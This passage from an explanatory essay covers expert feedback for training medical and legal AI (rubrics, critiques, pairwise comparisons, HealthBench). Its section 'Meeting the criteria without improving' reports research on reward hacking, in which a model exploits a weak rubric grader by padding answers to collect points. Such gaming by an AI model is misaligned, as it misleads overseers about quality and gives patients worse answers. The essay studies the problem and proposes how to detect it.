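The annotators weren't medical experts, and the gains were modest. A payment also measures only how far apart the two answers are, so a physician would have to say separately whether either is good enough to send.

### When scores miss real differences

If the task is to pick the best answer to one question, comparison can be much more informative than scoring. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge answers to questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 could score each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same answers directly and could still call a tie, it did so only 3.9% of the time.

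Most of the extra verdicts reflected real differences that GPT-5's scores didn't show. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores were tied but one answer had a higher reference score in the dataset. GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs when it compared the answers directly, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy was 66.3% where the reference scores were close and 94.1% where they were far apart.

Choosing an answer by score achieved 21.1% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one, while choosing by comparison achieved 61.2%. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures. The advantage of comparison was less consistent when GPT-5 chose among four answers.

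These results are compatible with the argument for cardinal labels because the two concern different decisions. In a larger set of 5,000 questions, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the overall agreement came from questions on which all the answers were good or all were poor. Scores like these can help a developer find questions a model handles badly, but they are a weak guide to which of four answers to send. Physicians may use a scale differently from GPT-5, although the people in Wang and colleagues' study also had preferences between answers they had rated the same.

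A developer could ask physicians to rate every answer and then follow up on the ties. If a physician gives both apixaban answers a 2 because they ignore the ibuprofen, asking her to choose between them adds little. If she gives two answers an 8, she can quickly compare them and pick the clearer one. If she gives both a 5, she may be undecided between them or missing a fact, so the developer should find out why before asking her to choose.

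## Critiques, corrections and expert-written checklists

A physician who gives two answers a 5 can usually explain why. She can say what is wrong with an answer, under what condition it would be right, and what change would make her accept it. A pairwise choice records none of this, even if it includes how strongly she prefers the winner, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

Take the physician who read the two answers about apixaban. Answer A recommended 5 milligrams twice a day, answer B recommended 2.5, and neither mentioned the ibuprofen. She could record her judgement in four ways:

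- **Comparison:** "B is better."
- **Critique:** "Both miss the ibuprofen, which adds to the risk of bleeding. At 82 he needs the lower dose only if he also weighs 60 kilograms or less or has high creatinine, and we know neither. I'd accept an answer that said so and sent him to his clinic."
- **Corrected answer:** "The usual dose is 5 milligrams twice a day. At your age it drops to 2.5 if you weigh 60 kilograms or less, or if a blood test shows high creatinine. Ask your clinic to confirm the dose before you start. Tell them about the ibuprofen too, because taking both makes serious bleeding more likely."
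- **Rubric:** a list of criteria with points for each, such as the one below.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Says that the dose depends on weight and creatinine | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Tells him to confirm the dose with his clinic | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Describes the signs of bleeding | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
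| Explains why he needs the drug | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends one dose without knowing his weight or creatinine | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | | −6 | −5 | 20 |

An answer can earn at most 25 points, so A scores −24% (−6/25), B scores −20% and the corrected answer scores 80%. The points are invented, but they show that B is slightly better than A, that both are poor, and why. They also show that the physician's own correction left out two useful things.

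### Turning words into a training signal

The usual loss for a reward model needs a winner and a loser, so a developer can't use a critique in it directly. But the developer can ask a language model to revise the original answer using the critique. If the revision fixes the fault, it can serve as a good example, or as the winner in a comparison with the original. The developer can also turn critiques into instructions for a model that judges new answers.

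*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the investment company Vanguard. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained why each one did or didn't find documents that answered the question. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria: a rewrite should keep the user's intent, keep important names and numbers, be specific enough and be well formed. They checked the rubric against the experts' grades, and a language model then applied it to new rewrites throughout training.

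Compared with a simple pass-or-fail reward, this improved how often the right document appeared in the top three results by up to 6%. The reward also included an automatic measure of the search results, so not all of the gain comes from the experts. The test used general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't show how well the method works in finance.

A corrected answer can be used as an example for the model to imitate, or as the preferred answer in a comparison with the one it replaced. The specialists who worked with Sencar and colleagues edited a model's answer when it was a useful starting point, and wrote a new one when it had basic errors or missed an essential distinction. All three senior specialists favoured the model trained on about 2,800 of these answers.

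With a rubric, a second language model marks whether each new answer meets each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. The physician doesn't have to read the new answers.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released the best-known set of expert rubrics, HealthBench, in 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric, and about 48,000 criteria in total. Physicians wrote the criteria, which are worth between −10 and 10 points each. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer gains 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The model GPT-4.1 marks each answer, and the score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn.

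The conversations cover seven themes, including emergencies, uncertain evidence and questions that leave out important facts. A rubric can therefore include points for asking for a missing fact.

Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 of the questions to test the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring 54.2% for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness. They lost points mostly by leaving things out, perhaps partly because they averaged 283 words. Some rubrics also included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to check for, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions contained it.

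Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, usually with two verdicts for each combination of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The automatic grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. In a sample of 3,000 verdicts, Agnoli and colleagues measured agreement of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.681 among the physicians. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and has a maximum of 1. A grader that always returned "met" would be right on the 77% of verdicts that are "met" but would score only about 0.44. Neither of the measured scores is high, so one verdict on one criterion is weak evidence.

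Differences in physicians' overall strictness explain little of the disagreement, unlike with plus disease. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Comparing answers, which cancels out differences in strictness, would therefore probably help less here.

Separate panels of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked a fact or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases without uncertainty and 13.4% of those where only the medicine itself was uncertain. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but only slightly, since these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

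Results for other medical rubrics are similar. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that criteria written for a specific case were more reproducible than several broad ratings, such as how clearly the system explained information. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared its automatic grader with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts, and the macro-F1 was 0.84 with one group and 0.81 with the other.

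### Training on rubric scores

Many developers train on rubrics with a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely. If the model writes A, B and the corrected answer about apixaban, their scores of −24%, −20% and 80% become advantages of −0.75, −0.67 and 1.41. Training then makes both unacceptable answers less likely, whereas a forced choice between A and B would make B more likely.

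But if the model writes only A and B, their advantages are −1 and 1, so B becomes more likely even though it scores −20%. The rubric gives an absolute score, but this method uses only the differences within the group. To stop the model from learning the better of two dangerous answers, a developer has to put a good answer in the group or set a minimum score.

The model learns nothing from plain "acceptable" or "unacceptable" labels when every answer in the group gets the same one, because all the advantages are zero. Bansal, Amer and colleagues calculate that a model with a 10% chance of success on each of eight attempts will fail all eight 43% of the time. Rubric points can still separate those eight failures.

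*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of training signal on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, for the model to imitate | 20.4% |
| Another model's rating of each answer | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
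| Rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics that a model derived from good answers worked about as well as rubrics that physicians wrote. A corrected answer may therefore contain much of what a physician would put in a checklist.

The table probably exaggerates the advantage of rubrics over other signals. HealthBench marks answers with rubrics, so it favours a model trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also used the same grader, GPT-4o-mini, for training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well.

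### Experts know more than they write down

A physician may recognise a bad answer without being able to list everything that makes it bad. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians' rubrics matched their own judgments. Twenty clinicians read several AI-written notes about the same patient visit, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. A language model scored both notes three times with the rubric. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

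Of the 5,797 rubrics created, 3,060 (53%) passed by reliably separating the notes that the rubric's author had ranked furthest apart. The others may have failed because the clinician left out what mattered to her or because the model misread what she wrote.

This is a good reason to test rubrics, and a comparison is an easy way to do it. The physician picks the better of two answers before she writes her criteria, and if the rubric favors the other answer, she looks for what is missing from it. Other experts can also review the criteria. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted on whether to keep each criterion and suggested improvements. A criterion stayed if at least two voted to keep it, and the developers used the suggestions to revise it.

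### Meeting the criteria without improving

A model in training may learn to score well with the grader in ways that don't help the patient. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with machine-written rubrics, then had three stronger models check the grader's verdicts.

The model learned to exploit the mistakes of a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. Early in medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that this grader had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger grader, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

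The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. A grader might give an apixaban answer all 7 points for saying that the dose depends on weight, although the criterion also mentions creatinine. Splitting the criterion in two should help.

A better grader also reduces the harm from an incomplete rubric, but doesn't eliminate it. Judges who rated the medical answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric scored overall quality 0.95 points lower after training with the strong grader, and 2.26 points lower after training with the weak one. Even after training with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

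Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because rubrics mostly give points for including things. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they studied and 76.1% in HealthBench. Of the 33 points that can be gained or lost in the apixaban rubric, 25 are of this kind. A model can collect them by adding sentences, and nothing in the rubric penalises a false claim that the physician didn't anticipate. The evidence is only correlational, and the judges were all models, so physicians might have been less harsh on the longer answers.

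More penalties might help, but Mahmoud and colleagues left that for future work. A developer can watch for gaming by having a second, stronger grader mark the same answers during training, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 steps. One grader may always be more lenient, which is harmless, but a growing gap between their scores is a warning. Developers could also show physicians answers from before and after training, without the rubric, and ask which is better overall. An ordinary pairwise comparison is useful here because it can reflect faults missing from the rubric.

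### When points add up to the wrong answer

Adding points means deciding how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Gunjal and colleagues give a rubric for a question about a man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives a bicarbonate deficit of 780 units, but a doctor should start with only about 150 over four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

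The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the safe dose and 3 for using the patient's data accurately. A dangerous answer that does the calculation correctly and then recommends all 780 units at once would get at least 8 of these points, while a safe answer that only says to give 150 units over four hours would get 5. Both would lose a point for not mentioning the risk of correcting too fast. A model wrote this rubric, but a physician could easily make the same mistake when assigning points.

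One solution is to add an acceptability threshold to the rubric by making some criteria compulsory, so that an answer with an unsafe dose scores zero whatever else it contains. Bansal, Amer and colleagues use a milder version, in which a rewrite that drifts from the user's question loses up to 60% of its search score.

The exact weights may matter less than expected. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the HealthBench score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% when the labels were included. But an average over 1,000 conversations could hide a few dangerous answers. Letting the grader read the whole rubric and choose one overall score also worked slightly better than adding up points. The expert then doesn't have to choose weights, but the grader makes the trade-offs in a way that nobody can see.

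None of this helps the oncologist who can't choose between more time alive and less time in hospital, because using any total score would mean making a choice she deliberately left open.

### Legal answers without weights

Ordering the criteria avoids the need for weights. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers started with 100 questions and reference answers written by experts. For each question they assembled six sets of ten passages, three with the passage containing the answer and three without it. Four AI models then answered from the passages alone.

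When the passages contain the answer, the researchers compare two replies on these points, in this order:

1. Does the reply attempt to answer?
2. Do the passages support it?
3. Is it legally correct?
4. Is it complete?

The judge picks the winner on the first point where the replies differ, so a fully supported but incomplete reply beats a complete but partially supported one. When the passages don't contain the answer, a reply in which the AI model declines to answer beats any attempt, even a correct one.

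Ranking criteria by priority still involves an extreme trade-off. If support comes first, no amount of completeness can make up for weaker support. Lawyers may well want that, but if the oncologist put survival first, one extra day of life would outweigh a month in hospital.

The researchers discarded 2,380 of the 3,600 comparisons because they were ties. If two models both invented a rule that wasn't in the passages, the pair was a tie, so the training pairs don't show that both replies were unacceptable. The labels on the individual replies show this, which is a good reason to keep those labels.

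Franzone and colleagues trained existing models to pick the better reply. One of them, Ministral-8B, was right 59.3% of the time before training and 67.6% after training on general comparisons of the same kind. Adding the legal comparisons didn't help at first. The researchers blame length, because a refusal is usually much shorter than an answer and a model can learn to prefer short or long replies instead of honest ones. After they rewrote replies to similar lengths, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Training raised accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about US housing law, but only from 56.4% to 60.7% on bar exam questions.

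Experts supplied the questions and reference answers, but language models labelled the replies. When three other models repeated the labelling, 91.7% of the winners stayed the same. This shows the procedure is stable, but it doesn't show that lawyers would agree with it. The researchers also didn't test whether the trained judges lead to better legal answers.

### What the writing costs

The main practical argument for clicks is that writing is slow. Sencar's seven specialists took about a year to produce their 2,800 answers. *ProfBench* (2025), which has rubrics for 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, notes that sets like this tend to be small because each task takes a long time and qualified people are hard to recruit.

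Shah's clinicians spent 919 hours on rubrics, or about 17.7 minutes and $29.50 per rubric. Only 1,646 rubrics went into use, which raises the time to about 34 minutes for each one used. But each was used to score 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions of the software, so the clinicians spent about half a minute per note. A physician could hardly read and compare two notes in that time. A rubric is worth writing when many answers to the same question need marking.

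A single rubric is much less useful when every question is new. Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic rubric for all medical questions worked worse than rubrics written for individual questions. The Vanguard experts needed only one because rewriting a search query is a narrow task.

Language models can write rubrics for about $0.02 each. In the later experiments by Shah and colleagues, a model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. But two clinicians' rubrics put only about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, so that isn't a high standard. By then most notes scored close to full marks, which left little to rank. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes the product they were testing. A cheap compromise is to have a model draft the rubric and a physician correct it.

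### Asking for priorities first

A rubric usually covers one question, but Flanigan and Si suggest asking an expert for priorities that apply to all her judgements. After describing them, she makes comparisons, and the developer asks her to explain her choices. If an explanation reveals a new priority, the developer adds it to the list and reinterprets her earlier choices.

Suppose a physician has said that she cares about clear reasons and safety warnings. She sees two answers, the first ahead by 0.5 on reasons and the second ahead by 0.3 on warnings, and picks the first. If she gives weight w to reasons and 1 − w to warnings, then 0.5w must be greater than 0.3(1 − w), so w is more than 0.375. The developer concludes that she cares a good deal about reasons.

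Then she explains that she picked the first answer because it was shorter. If it leads by 0.4 on brevity, her choice is consistent with a weight of zero on reasons and 0.5 each on brevity and warnings, because its lead on brevity (0.4 × 0.5) outweighs its deficit on warnings (0.3 × 0.5). The developer can no longer infer from her choice that she cares about reasons. Without her explanation, the developer would have trained the model to give her longer justifications when she wanted brevity.

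Flanigan and Si accept that people may not mention every priority, but they expect the most important ones to come up early. That seems plausible for a physician's worry about bleeding, and less so for habits she no longer notices. People can also give explanations that sound good but had little to do with their choice. The developer can check whether the physician's stated priorities predict her next ten comparisons.

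The developer also doesn't need exact numbers for each priority. Flanigan and Si doubt that people have such numbers, and suggest that the system should treat the meaning of a priority as uncertain and prompt the expert again when that meaning would affect a decision. If "safe" could mean either "mentions every risk" or "doesn't frighten the patient into stopping the drug", the physician can say which she meant, or that she meant both.
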